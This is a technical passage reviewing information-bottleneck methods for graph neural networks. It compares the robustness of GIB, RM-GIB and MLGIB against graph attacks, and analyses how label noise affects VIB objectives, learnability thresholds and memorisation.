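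$$C_A^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z_A^{(l)}|A,Z_X^{(l-1)})}{q(Z_A^{(l)})}\right], \qquad C_X^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z_X^{(l)}|Z_X^{(l-1)},Z_A^{(l)})}{q(Z_X^{(l)})}\right]$$

$C_A$ is the structural penalty, applied in the layers $S_A$, and $C_X$ is the feature penalty, applied in the layers $S_X$. Wu and colleagues apply the structural penalty in every layer and the feature penalty only in the second-to-last layer. The bound would hold with the structural penalty in the last layer alone, so the extra terms make it looser, but they restrict false edges earlier in the network. The prior for the node representations is a learned mixture of 100 Gaussians, which can fit separate clusters of nodes better than VIB's usual single Gaussian.

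For the prediction term, they use a decoder that predicts each node's label separately:

$$I(Y;Z_X^{(L)}) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v \log q(Y_v|Z_{X,v}^{(L)})\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the full set of labels and $H(Y)$ is their joint entropy. The bound holds even though neighbouring labels are correlated, because ignoring the correlation only makes the decoder worse, so training still uses the ordinary cross-entropy. But training estimates the averages in these bounds from a single graph, so a low measured penalty does not prove that the representation contains little information about the graph.

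### Sampling neighbours from attention weights

Wu and colleagues built GIB on the graph attention network (GAT), which computes a weight for each neighbour and takes a weighted average of their representations. GIB instead uses the attention scores as probabilities for sampling neighbours. For each node, it considers candidates up to one or two hops away.

The sampling step has two versions. GIB-Cat uses a categorical distribution. A softmax makes the probabilities of the candidates at each distance sum to 1, and the network draws $k$ of them with replacement. GIB-Bern uses Bernoulli distributions. A sigmoid turns each score into a separate probability, and the network keeps or drops each candidate independently, so it can drop all of them. Because GIB-Cat has to draw from the candidates at each distance, it always selects a false neighbour that is the only candidate at its distance.

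One training step goes as follows:

1. The layer transforms each node's representation with learned weights and computes an attention score for every node and candidate neighbour.
2. It samples neighbours using the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the yes-or-no choice with a nearly discrete weight so that gradients can pass through it.
3. It adds up the sampled neighbours' transformed representations. Half of the resulting numbers give the means of a Gaussian and the other half give its variances, and the new representation is a draw from this Gaussian.
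4. After the last layer, a linear classifier predicts the labels. As in VIB, backpropagation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

$$L = \sum_v \text{cross-entropy}_v + \beta_1 \sum_{l \in S_A} C_A^{(l)} + \beta_2 \sum_{l \in S_X} C_X^{(l)}$$

Each penalty has its own multiplier, so their strengths can differ. Training lasts 2,000 epochs. Both penalties are off for the first quarter, increase gradually during the second, and then stay constant. In a timing test with two layers, GIB-Bern took 84 seconds and GIB-Cat 98, compared with 51 for GAT.

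### The penalty for one false neighbour

Suppose a paper has three neighbours, two genuine and one spurious. In GIB-Bern, the structural penalty for this paper is

$$\sum_{u=1}^{3}\left[\phi_u \log_2\frac{\phi_u}{\alpha} + (1-\phi_u)\log_2\frac{1-\phi_u}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

where $\phi_u$ is the probability of keeping neighbour $u$ and $\alpha$ is the prior probability of keeping any neighbour. Wu and colleagues fix $\alpha$ at 0.5. The table compares that choice with a prior of 0.1, with penalties in bits. The network keeps each genuine neighbour with probability 0.9 throughout.

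| Probability of keeping the spurious neighbour | Penalty, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.59 | 7.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 5.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 5.07 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is the same whether the network drops the spurious neighbour nine times out of ten or keeps it nine times out of ten. The penalty is lowest when the network keeps the neighbour half the time. It therefore pushes the probability of keeping each edge towards 0.5, and only the prediction loss can push the network towards removing the spurious one. A smaller $\alpha$ would favour removal, but it would also increase the penalty for keeping genuine neighbours.

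GIB-Cat has the same limitation because its prior is uniform. If it gives the two genuine neighbours probabilities of 0.45 each and the spurious one 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 bits, whereas giving all three equal probabilities incurs no penalty.

Labels are also scarce in the standard tests. In the Cora citation network, only 140 of 2,708 papers have training labels, so for most papers the neural network has to weight the neighbours using attention scores it learned elsewhere in the graph.

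### Node classification under attack

Wu and colleagues tested GIB on three citation networks, Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, where the task is to predict each paper's topic. They used Nettack, an attack that changes a few edges or features to make the network misclassify one chosen paper. They allowed one to four changes per paper, made either after training (evasion) or before (poisoning). In each of five runs, they attacked 40 papers: ten that the network classified confidently, ten that it only just classified correctly, and 20 chosen at random.

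They compared GIB with GAT and with the graph convolutional network (GCN), which averages neighbours using fixed weights. They also included two defences, GCNJaccard and RGCN. GCNJaccard deletes edges between papers with dissimilar words before training. RGCN represents nodes as Gaussians and gives less weight to those with high variance. These are some of the accuracies on the attacked papers, in per cent.

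| Graph and attack | GCN | GCNJaccard | RGCN | GAT | GIB-Cat | GIB-Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed, no attack | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Pubmed, 1 change after training | 39.5 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Pubmed, 4 changes after training | 31.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Cora, 1 change after training | 51.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
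| Cora, 4 changes after training | 26.0 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Citeseer, 1 change before training | 29.0 | 42.5 | 31.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Citeseer, 4 changes before training | 13.0 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The paper's headline gains of up to 31.3% for GIB-Cat and 34.0% for GIB-Bern come from the most favourable case, Pubmed with a single change. They are percentage-point gains over GAT, averaged over evasion and poisoning. Across all attack settings, GIB-Cat's average gain over GAT was 14.4 points on Pubmed and 8.9 on Cora, and GIB-Bern's gains were similar. On Pubmed, GIB was already 6.5 to 7.6 points ahead of GAT before any attack, and its advantage almost disappeared at four changes.

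When the attack on Citeseer came before training, both versions of GIB did worse than GAT at every number of changes tested. Wu and colleagues attribute GCNJaccard's success on Citeseer to the graph's sparseness. Half of the attacked papers have only one neighbour, so the most effective attack is to add a false neighbour with very different words, and GCNJaccard deletes such edges. Sparseness can't be the whole explanation for GIB's failure, because 42.5% of the attacked Pubmed papers also have only one neighbour.

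Nettack's changes also violate an assumption of Achille and Soatto's nuisance bound, which requires noise to be independent of the labels. At least 99% of the changes were to edges, mostly additions, and over 98% of the added edges joined papers from different classes, so the false edges are related to the labels. The bound therefore gives no guarantee against this attack, even for a perfectly optimised GIB.

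On Cora, Wu and colleagues tested the two parts of GIB separately. With only the structural part, accuracy under attack was on average 0.9 points below the full GIB-Cat and 0.4 points below the full GIB-Bern. The feature part alone achieved about half of GIB-Cat's gain over GAT. Each part combines random sampling with an information penalty, but none of these tests used the sampling without the penalty. GIB also drew neighbours from two hops away within a single layer, which GAT does not do. Some of GIB's robustness may therefore come from the sampling or the two-hop neighbours rather than from compression.

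Nettack may be too weak an attack to show how robust GIB is, because it plans its changes using a simplified GCN and so does not exploit weaknesses in GIB's own sampling. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed attacks specifically for seven popular graph defences, including GCNJaccard and RGCN. These attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN. GIB was not among the seven, so its robustness to a tailored attack remains uncertain.

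### Random noise in the features

Wu and colleagues also tested noise that does not depend on the network. After training, they added Gaussian noise to the features of every paper, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the average, over all papers, of each paper's largest feature. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the highest noise level and include versions of GIB with only the structural part.

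| Graph | GAT | Structure only, Cat | Structure only, Bern | GIB-Cat | GIB-Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.8 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Pubmed | 43.7 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 48.2 |
| Citeseer | 33.8 | 35.6 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 46.1 |

The feature part clearly helped on Pubmed, where the structural part alone did slightly worse than GAT. On Cora, the structural part accounts for nearly all the gain, even though the noise was only in the features. At the lowest noise level on Citeseer, GAT scored 55.8%, higher than GIB-Cat (54.9%) and GIB-Bern (54.4%), although the paper describes GIB as consistently better than the methods without a bottleneck.

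### Filtering neighbours before their features mix

A simpler option is to add the VIB loss to an ordinary graph network. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried this with a GCN in *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy*. They attacked the graph with Nettack and with Metattack, which changes edges to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The accuracies below are in per cent.

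| Graph | Method | Clean | Metattack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 73.2 | 61.9 | 54.6 |
| Cora | GCN with VIB loss | 73.1 | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 72.1 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Citeseer | GCN with VIB loss | 71.5 | 66.8 | 63.1 |

The VIB loss helped in all four attacked cases but left most of the damage. On Cora, it recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost to Metattack and 20% of that lost to Nettack. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the way a GCN combines each node with its neighbours. The loss compresses the resulting representation but has no separate way to reject a false neighbour.

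Their own method, RM-GIB, compresses each node's features and selects its neighbours separately, before any message passing. For a node with features $x$ and neighbours $\mathcal{N}$, one small network produces a noisy code $z_x$ from the features alone, as VIB does. Another selects a subset of neighbours, $\mathcal{N}_S$, keeping neighbour $u$ with probability

$$p_u = \text{sigmoid}\big(f_n(x_u)^\top f_n(x)\big)$$

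Here $f_n$ is a network applied to the original features of each node. The selection therefore doesn't rely on representations that false edges have already contaminated, as GIB's attention scores can after its first layer. Given the original features and neighbours, the two random choices are independent, so the compression term splits into two:

$$I(z_x,\mathcal{N}_S;x,\mathcal{N}) \le I(z_x;x) + I(\mathcal{N}_S;x,\mathcal{N})$$

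The bound on the second part is the same Bernoulli penalty as in GIB-Bern, with a prior probability $r$ in place of $\alpha$. As with GIB-Bern, it is difficult to separate genuine neighbours from false ones, and Dai and colleagues argue that a small set of labels may not provide enough guidance.

They therefore add a training signal that needs no labels. A separate network learns to distinguish pairs of nodes that share an edge from random pairs, using only their features. If an existing edge scores below a set threshold, RM-GIB treats it as probably false and learns to lower $p_u$; otherwise it learns to raise $p_u$. This brings back the assumption that false neighbours have dissimilar features, which Wu and colleagues had criticised in GCNJaccard. An attacker who knows about the filter could add edges between papers with similar words but different topics.

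RM-GIB also predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, then retrains with these pseudo-labels included. The pseudo-labels are meant mainly to protect privacy by making it harder for an attacker to work out which nodes had labels during training. RSGNN is another defence that learns to give suspicious edges less weight. The accuracies of RM-GIB and some of the other methods under attack were as follows, in per cent.

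| Graph and attack | GCN | GIB | GCNJaccard | RSGNN | RM-GIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 61.9 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| Cora, Nettack | 54.6 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 64.1 | 66.8 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 62.3 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Pubmed, Metattack | 67.5 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 68.2 | 67.5 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 75.0 |

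Dai and colleagues found that GIB did worse than a plain GCN on Pubmed, the graph on which it had shown its largest gains in 2020. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Dai and colleagues used different training labels and let Nettack target 15% of all nodes. But the reversal suggests that GIB's advantage on Pubmed depends heavily on how it is tested.

RM-GIB beat GIB in all six cases, by between 5.3 and 15.8 points. Some of that gain comes from the pseudo-labels, which the GIB in this table did not have. In an ablation on Cora, GIB with pseudo-labels was still less accurate than RM-GIB, especially under attack. Removing the self-supervised signal from RM-GIB also made it less accurate. These results support the idea that compression works better when something else helps to identify the false edges. RSGNN, which has no bottleneck, was more accurate than RM-GIB in two of the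 six cases.

Another approach is to show the network examples of the corruption. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, simulate attacks during training and use no labels at all. If $S$ is the clean neighbourhood of a node, $S'$ is the attacked version and $Z'$ is the representation computed from $S'$, then

$$I(S';Z') = I(S;Z') + I(S';Z'|S)$$

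Training increases the first part, which is information about the clean neighbourhood, and decreases the second, which is information that the attack introduced. Searching through possible edge changes takes a lot of computation, so the simulated attacks change only features. Wang and colleagues argue that edge changes and feature changes have similar effects in graph networks, and prove this for a simplified network. The method treats the training graph as clean, so it is poorly suited to a citation database that already contains false edges.

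### Messages between nodes with several labels

A genuine edge can also carry irrelevant information. In a co-authorship network, a database researcher who also works on machine learning may have a co-author labelled with databases and information retrieval. The co-author's database label helps to predict the researcher's fields, but the retrieval label does not. In *MLGIB*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) call such irrelevant labels "label noise", although the labels are correct.

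Their multi-label graph information bottleneck (MLGIB), which appeared in May 2026, compresses the messages between nodes instead of the node representations. It first learns which labels tend to occur together and favours neighbours whose predicted labels are related to the node's own. It then draws each message from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on both the sender and the receiver, so one author can send different information to different co-authors. If $Z_H^{(L)}$ stands for the messages in the last layer, $\mathcal{D}_s$ for the data of the nodes that send them and $Y_t$ for the labels of the nodes that receive them, the objective is

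$$-I(Y_t;Z_H^{(L)}) + \beta\, I(\mathcal{D}_s;Z_H^{(L)})$$

On DBLP, a co-authorship network with four research fields, MLGIB got 6.6% of its yes-or-no label decisions wrong, compared with 8.8% for GCN and 9.9% for GIB. It also did better than GIB on a network of bloggers and one of proteins. Removing the message component reduced performance more than removing neighbour selection on most measures. On Delve, a citation network with 1.2 million papers, average precision across labels fell from 0.44 to 0.11 without the message component and to 0.26 without neighbour selection. But these ablations remove whole components, including their learned layers, so they do not isolate the effect of compression. The experiments used β between 0 and 0.001, so the information penalty had little weight in the loss.

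The paper also tests random false edges, which are closer to ordinary database errors than Nettack's choices and satisfy the nuisance bound's independence assumption. It adds increasing numbers of these edges to DBLP, until the graph has twice as many edges as it had originally. Every method became less accurate, but MLGIB's accuracy fell most slowly.

This is encouraging evidence about random noise, but it comes from one favourable graph. DBLP is the only one of the four main datasets in which most neighbours have similar labels, and according to the paper, MLGIB may perform poorly when neighbours' labels are nearly unrelated. False edges would then be harder to distinguish from genuine ones.

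All these experiments corrupt the inputs but not the supplied training labels. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* uses GIB as a baseline for node classification with wrong labels. In link prediction, a false edge can itself be a wrong label.

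## What noisy labels do to the objective

When some training labels are wrong, the prediction term rewards information about the observed labels, $I(Z;\tilde{Y})$, instead of the clean ones. On a finite training set that the network can memorise, this makes the representation encode the errors. Huang, Sun and colleagues argue in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* that this happens because information about the observed labels includes information about the wrong ones. Their argument fails for class-conditional noise with unlimited data.

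### Errors that the input does not reveal

Suppose annotators mislabel a random fifth of dog photographs as "cat". Nothing in a new dog photograph indicates whether its annotator will mislabel it, so no representation computed from the photograph can contain that information. In general, class-conditional noise means that $I(X;\tilde{Y}|Y) = 0$, and by the data-processing inequality $I(Z;\tilde{Y}|Y) = 0$ for every encoder. All the information in $Z$ about the observed label is then information about the clean label, so raising $I(Z;\tilde{Y})$ cannot add information about the errors.

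If the noise is also reversible, the observed and clean labels have the same minimal sufficient representation. With $T_{ij}$ as the probability that class $i$ receives label $j$, the probabilities of the observed labels are

$$p(\tilde{y}=j\,|\,x) = \sum_i T_{ij}\, p(y=i\,|\,x)$$

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the noisy label probabilities as a linear map of the clean ones. If the map's matrix $T$ is invertible, the clean probabilities can be recovered from the noisy ones, and *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) uses the inverse to do this. For example, if a blurry photograph has a 0.9 probability of showing a dog and annotators flip 20% of labels in each direction, its observed label is "dog" with probability 0.74. Inverting the map gives $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9$.

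A minimal sufficient representation merges two inputs exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the target. Because the map from clean to noisy label probabilities is invertible, two inputs have the same noisy probabilities exactly when they have the same clean ones. The representation therefore merges the same inputs whether it is trained on clean or noisy labels.

A good representation can still lead to bad decisions. *L_DMI* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a careless annotator who labels every benign scan correctly but calls 90% of malignant ones benign. This noise is invertible, so a minimal sufficient representation still separates scans that are certainly malignant, which have a 10% chance of the label "malignant", from scans that are certainly benign, which have no chance of it. But a classifier that predicts the most likely observed label calls every scan benign.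 Symmetric noise does not cause this problem as long as the correct label remains the most common one.

When $T$ is not invertible, the noise destroys information about the classes. If annotators cannot tell wolves from dogs and label 70% of each "dog" and 30% "wolf", the observed labels do not depend on which of the two animals is shown, so the minimal representation merges the two species. With two classes, flipping half of the labels in each class has the same effect.

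### Noise can change what compression discards

The equivalence applies to representations that keep all the information about the target. When β is positive, discarding some of that information can improve the objective, and label noise affects which information is discarded first.

Suppose dogs and cats are equally common, and annotators label all the dogs correctly but label half the cats "dog". One code marks 60% of the cats and gives every other photograph the same value. Another does the same for 50% of the dogs. The cat code contains 0.40 bits about the clean label and the dog code 0.31. But the cat code contains only 0.10 bits about the observed label, compared with 0.12 for the dog code, because a marked cat could have either label while a marked dog is always labelled "dog". The dog code also has the smaller compression term, 0.81 bits against 0.88, so with noisy labels it scores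 better on the exact objective at every β.

Xu and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind to show that mutual information can rank two classifiers differently on noisy and clean labels. *Beyond Images* (2022) shows that, with two classes, two features keep the same order on clean labels if their information about the noisy labels differs by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, which depends on the flip rates. For a related measure based on total variation distance, the tolerance is zero whenever the two flip rates add up to less than 1.

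So class-conditional noise can change which true distinctions a compressed representation keeps, although it cannot make the representation encode the errors.

### Memorising a finite training set

When each photograph appears only once in a training set, the photograph determines its observed label, even if that label is wrong. An encoder can therefore extract information about the label errors from the input.

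Compression does not prevent this. Suppose a training set has 1,000 different photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, with 20% of the labels in each class flipped. A code for the true species and a code for the observed label both have a compression term of 1 bit, but the species code contains only 0.28 bits about the observed label, while the label code contains the full 1 bit. The objective on the training set is therefore lower for the label code, at $\beta - 1$ compared with $\beta - 0.28$. By Kolchinsky and colleagues' result for deterministic labels, the exact optimum on the training set for every β between 0 and 1 contains all the information in the observed labels, including the wrong ones.

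However, the network must store the exceptions in its weights to produce the memorising code, and $I(Z;X)$ does not measure that storage. Achille and Soatto measured it by training networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The information in the weights grew by about 3 nats per image, close to the 2.30 nats needed to specify one of ten labels.

They also trained networks with a penalty on this stored information. Storing a random label lowers the prediction loss by about as much as it adds to the stored information, so in theory a network should memorise every label when the penalty's multiplier is below 1 and none when it is above 1. In their experiments, all the networks switched sharply from complete overfitting to underfitting before the multiplier reached 1.

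Fischer lists memorising random labels among the failures caused by keeping too much information about the training data, and reports that more compressed models do better. This is compatible with the argument above, because a trained bottleneck adds noise to the representation and has limited capacity, and both can make exceptions harder to store. In that case, the protection comes from these practical restrictions, since the exact compression term treats the species and the observed label alike.

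Memorised errors don't necessarily damage the whole network. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared representations from networks without a bottleneck. They took each test image's nearest neighbour in one representation and measured how close the two images were in another. If nearest neighbours in the first representation are also close in the second, the first predicts the second. They used small networks on 4,000 MNIST digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and varied the width of each.

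In very wide networks, moderate label noise barely changed the hidden representations. Most of the damage appeared in the class scores that the last layer computes from them. In narrow networks, training with noisy labels produced more informative hidden representations than training with clean ones. Completely random labels were much more harmful. Wide networks trained on them had hidden representations that contained less information than those of untrained networks with random weights.

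These results suggest that a network can learn useful features and still fit wrong labels in its last layer. But nearest neighbours are a coarse measure. In a wide layer, small differences that hardly affect which images are neighbours may let the last layer pick out individual mislabelled images.

### The β above which nothing is learned

Label noise also reduces the reward for a good representation, so a β that works with clean labels can be too large for noisy ones. Wu, Fischer and colleagues prove that every dataset has a critical β above which a constant representation minimises the exact objective and below which some other representation does better.

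They also give a lower limit on the critical value. For any group of inputs $\Omega$, a non-trivial representation is optimal if

$$\beta < \frac{\sum_{\tilde{y}} p(\tilde{y}|\Omega)^2 / p(\tilde{y}) \; - 1}{1/p(\Omega) - 1}$$

The numerator is large when the group's labels are predictable and rare elsewhere, and the denominator is small when the group is common. Wu, Fischer and colleagues call the group that gives the highest limit the "conspicuous subset".

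For the MNIST 0s and 1s with 20% of labels flipped, the guarantee comes from applying this formula to the group of all images of 0. They make up half the data, so the denominator is 1. The numerator is $0.8^2/0.5 + 0.2^2/0.5 - 1 = 0.36$, or $(1 - 2 \times 0.2)^2$. This is slightly above 0.31, the value at which the trained networks began to learn.

The square comes from codes that contain very little information. Suppose a code copies the digit but flips it almost half the time, so that its correlation with the digit is a small number $c$. The code's information about the digit is then roughly proportional to $c^2$. Its correlation with the observed label is $0.6c$, so its information about that label is 0.36 times its information about the digit. For two balanced classes with symmetric flips, no code achieves a higher ratio, so 0.36 is the exact threshold.

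Near the threshold, the best code is noisy. At β = 0.3, a code that always gives the correct digit is worse than a constant, because it contains 0.28 bits about the observed label but has a penalty of 0.3. The best code gives the wrong digit about 13% of the time. It contains 0.15 bits about the observed label and has a penalty of 0.135, so it is only slightly better than a constant.

Wu, Fischer and colleagues tested the formula most thoroughly on two well-separated clusters of points, with label-flip rates from 2% to 48%. They trained VIB networks at many values of β and recorded the value at which the representation first contained information about the input.

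| Labels flipped | Predicted critical β | Observed critical β |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 48% | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

The prediction was within about 7% at all 24 flip rates tested. Some observed values are slightly above the exact threshold, probably because of the spacing between the tested values of β. On MNIST, networks with 128 units per hidden layer needed a smaller β to start learning than networks with 512, so the threshold for a trained network also depends on its capacity.

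The average error rate alone does not determine the threshold. For CIFAR-10, Wu, Fischer and colleagues used uneven noise in which 28% of cats were labelled "dog" and 15% of cars "truck", with an average error rate of 20%. The predicted and observed thresholds were both about 0.95, far above the 0.36 for two balanced classes with the same error rate. This is probably because the labels still separate vehicles from animals almost perfectly. In their table of error probabilities, fewer than 1% of vehicles received an animal's label, and vice versa. Taking all the vehicles as $\Omega$ gives a limit of about 0.97, if each image identifies its class.

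But a network that only separates vehicles from animals is not much use as a ten-class classifier. Applied to cats and dogs alone as a two-class problem, the same formula gives a limit of only about 0.21. Wu's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Intelligence, physics and information*, reports further transitions on the noisy CIFAR-10 labels and interprets such transitions as the learning of new classes. A β below the first threshold therefore guarantees a non-constant optimal representation but not useful accuracy.

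### Measured failures of VIB and GIB

Huang and colleagues trained VIB on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of label noise. For symmetric noise, they replaced a chosen share of labels with labels drawn uniformly from all ten classes, so some replacements are correct by chance. They also used CIFAR-10N, a version of the dataset labelled by human workers, whose mistakes depend partly on the image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for VIB and the nonlinear information bottleneck.

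| Training labels | VIB | Nonlinear bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| Symmetric noise, 20% | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| Symmetric noise, 50% | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| Asymmetric noise, 40% | 79.3 | 78.2 |

Both methods lose accuracy as the noise grows, but neither fails completely. VIB's collapse occurred in a preliminary experiment that compared it, at β = 0.01, with a plain ResNet34, a standard image classifier. With 50% symmetric noise, the ResNet scored 79.4% and VIB scored 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The table shows VIB at 72.6% with the same noise, and Huang and colleagues list values of β from 0.1 down to 0.00001 for their experiments. The collapse therefore depends on the training settings, and probably on β in particular. Even the better VIB result is almost seven points below the ResNet, so compression did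 not protect the network from wrong labels.

The preliminary results also list 77.8% for the ResNet and 73.8% for VIB under 40% asymmetric noise, but this comparison is less reliable. In the full results, VIB scores 79.3% under that noise and 73.8% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, and according to the appendix, the preliminary experiment used CIFAR-10N. The 73.8% figure is therefore probably for CIFAR-10N's human labels, whose errors are partly predictable from the input.

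Huang and colleagues trained GIB on the Cora citation graph with 40% uniform label noise. Test accuracy was 69.5% after 20 epochs, then fell steadily to 55.1% by epoch 100. They attribute the fall to the network gradually fitting the wrong labels, and found that it was steeper with more noise. This is plausible because the training set has only 20 labelled papers per class. In their full results, GIB reaches 71.6% on Cora with the same type and amount of noise, so the 55.1% reflects how long that run continued and understates what GIB can achieve.

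On DBLP, another of the graphs tested, the pattern of errors also matters. Pair noise gives all mislabelled examples from a class the same wrong label, while uniform noise spreads them across the other classes. The figures are GIB's accuracy in per cent.

| Noise | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75.3 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 57.2 |
| Pair | 75.3 | 74.7 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 46.6 |

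Both kinds of noise are invertible at these rates, so with unlimited data they would leave the minimal sufficient representation unchanged. But with 20 labels per class, 40% noise leaves only about 12 correct. Pair noise gives the other eight the same wrong label, while uniform noise splits them among three classes. Under pair noise, a few extra errors by chance can therefore make the wrong label as common as the right one, which is much less likely under uniform noise.

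### Why VIB collapsed at β = 0.01

Huang and colleagues do not compare their β with the learnability threshold, but the conspicuous-subset formula makes this easy to do. With 50% symmetric noise as they define it, an image keeps its correct label with probability 0.55 and receives each of the nine others with probability 0.05. Taking one class as $\Omega$,

$$\frac{(0.55^2 + 9 \times 0.05^2)/0.1 - 1}{1/0.1 - 1} = \frac{2.25}{9} = 0.25$$

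If instead exactly half the labels were wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, the result would be 0.20. Both calculations assume that each image identifies its class. A β of 0.01 is at least 20 times smaller than either result, so the exact objective has a non-trivial optimum and does not explain the collapse.

If VIB's compression bound is loose, the penalty could outweigh the benefit of a useful representation, but at β = 0.01 the bound would have to be extremely loose. Knowing the correct class reduces the uncertainty about the noisy label by 0.90 bits. The penalty would cancel this gain only if the measured KL divergence reached 90 bits, whereas a perfect code for ten classes needs only 3.32 bits.

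VIB's single Gaussian prior increases the penalty on such a code, but a constant representation is still not the best solution for the VIB loss unless the network is far less capable than the ResNet. Suppose the encoder places the ten class means in nine dimensions, each 3 units from every other, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and leaves the other dimensions at the prior. A decoder then confuses at most about 1% of the codes, and the KL divergence is about 7 bits, which adds 0.07 bits to the loss at β = 0.01. Even an encoder that recognised only 80% of images, close to the plain ResNet's accuracy, would gain about 0.59 bits of information about the noisy labels.

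That leaves optimisation as the most likely explanation, meaning that a good solution exists but training does not reach it. Early in training, the representation contains little information about the class, so the prediction loss gives the encoder only a weak signal, and label noise weakens it further. Meanwhile, the compression penalty pulls the representation of every image towards the same Gaussian from the first step. A constant representation is hard to escape because, as Wu, Fischer and colleagues prove, it is a stationary point of the objective, where small changes to the encoder have no first-order effect.

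Their own CIFAR-10 experiment shows this kind of failure. The predicted threshold was about 0.95, but VIB networks trained from scratch learned only when β was below 0.4. Wu, Fischer and colleagues therefore started each network at β = 0.01 and raised it to the target over 10,000 steps. The networks then learned at values of β up to the threshold, and their accuracy stayed stable for most of the next 200,000 steps. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) describes a similar start for 251 more networks trained on these noisy labels, with final values of β from 0.17 to 1.

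The comparison with the collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiment is not exact. In Wu, Fischer and colleagues' experiment, training from scratch failed at values of β within a factor of about 2.4 of the threshold, while the collapse happened at a value 25 times below it. Wu, Fischer and colleagues also used ten-number representations with a fixed amount of noise and a flexible learned prior, while Huang and colleagues used 128 numbers, learned noise levels and a standard Gaussian prior. With 128 dimensions, the initial penalty can be large even though a trained encoder could avoid most of it.

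A direct test would be to train Huang and colleagues' network at β = 0.00001 and then raise β slowly to 0.01. If the network remained accurate, optimisation would have caused the original failure. If it still collapsed, the cause would more likely be the network's capacity or an implementation detail.

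## Methods for keeping wrong labels out of the model

Even if training avoids a collapse, the network can memorise wrong labels. One remedy limits how much information the weights can store about individual labels. Another gives the network two representations, so that one can hold the clean label information and the other can hold the errors.

### Label information in the weights

Let $\mathbf{x}$ stand for all the inputs in a training set, $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ for their observed labels and $w$ for the trained weights. The weights are a random variable because they depend on which examples are in the training set and on random choices during training. For a known data distribution, Achille and Soatto measure memorisation as $I(w;\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x})$, the information that the weights contain about the labels once the inputs are known.

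Treating the distribution as known means that the measure excludes general rules the network has learned. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of dogs and cats, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. Someone who can recognise the animals and knows the error rate still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each label, or 722 bits in total. A network that reproduces every observed label contains all 722 bits, while one that has only learned to tell dogs from cats contains almost none of them.

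The usual training loss rewards memorisation. If $f(\tilde{y}|x,w)$ is the probability that the network gives to a label, the expected cross-entropy on the training set is

$$H(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x}) - I(w;\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x}) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}\big[p(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x},w)\,\|\,f(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x},w)\big]$$

The first term, 722 bits in the example, does not depend on the network, and the last term is never negative. The expected loss can therefore fall below 722 bits only if the network memorises labels.

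Achille and Soatto counter this with a penalty, $\lambda I(w;\mathcal{D})$, on all the information that the weights contain about the training set $\mathcal{D}$. This total is at least as large as the memorised part. To make it computable, they multiply each weight by random noise and let training adjust the noise level, since noisier weights store less. The calculation leaves an unknown constant, so it measures only changes in the stored information. The figure of about 3 nats per image is the increase they found when they replaced the real labels of 30,000 CIFAR-10 images with random ones.

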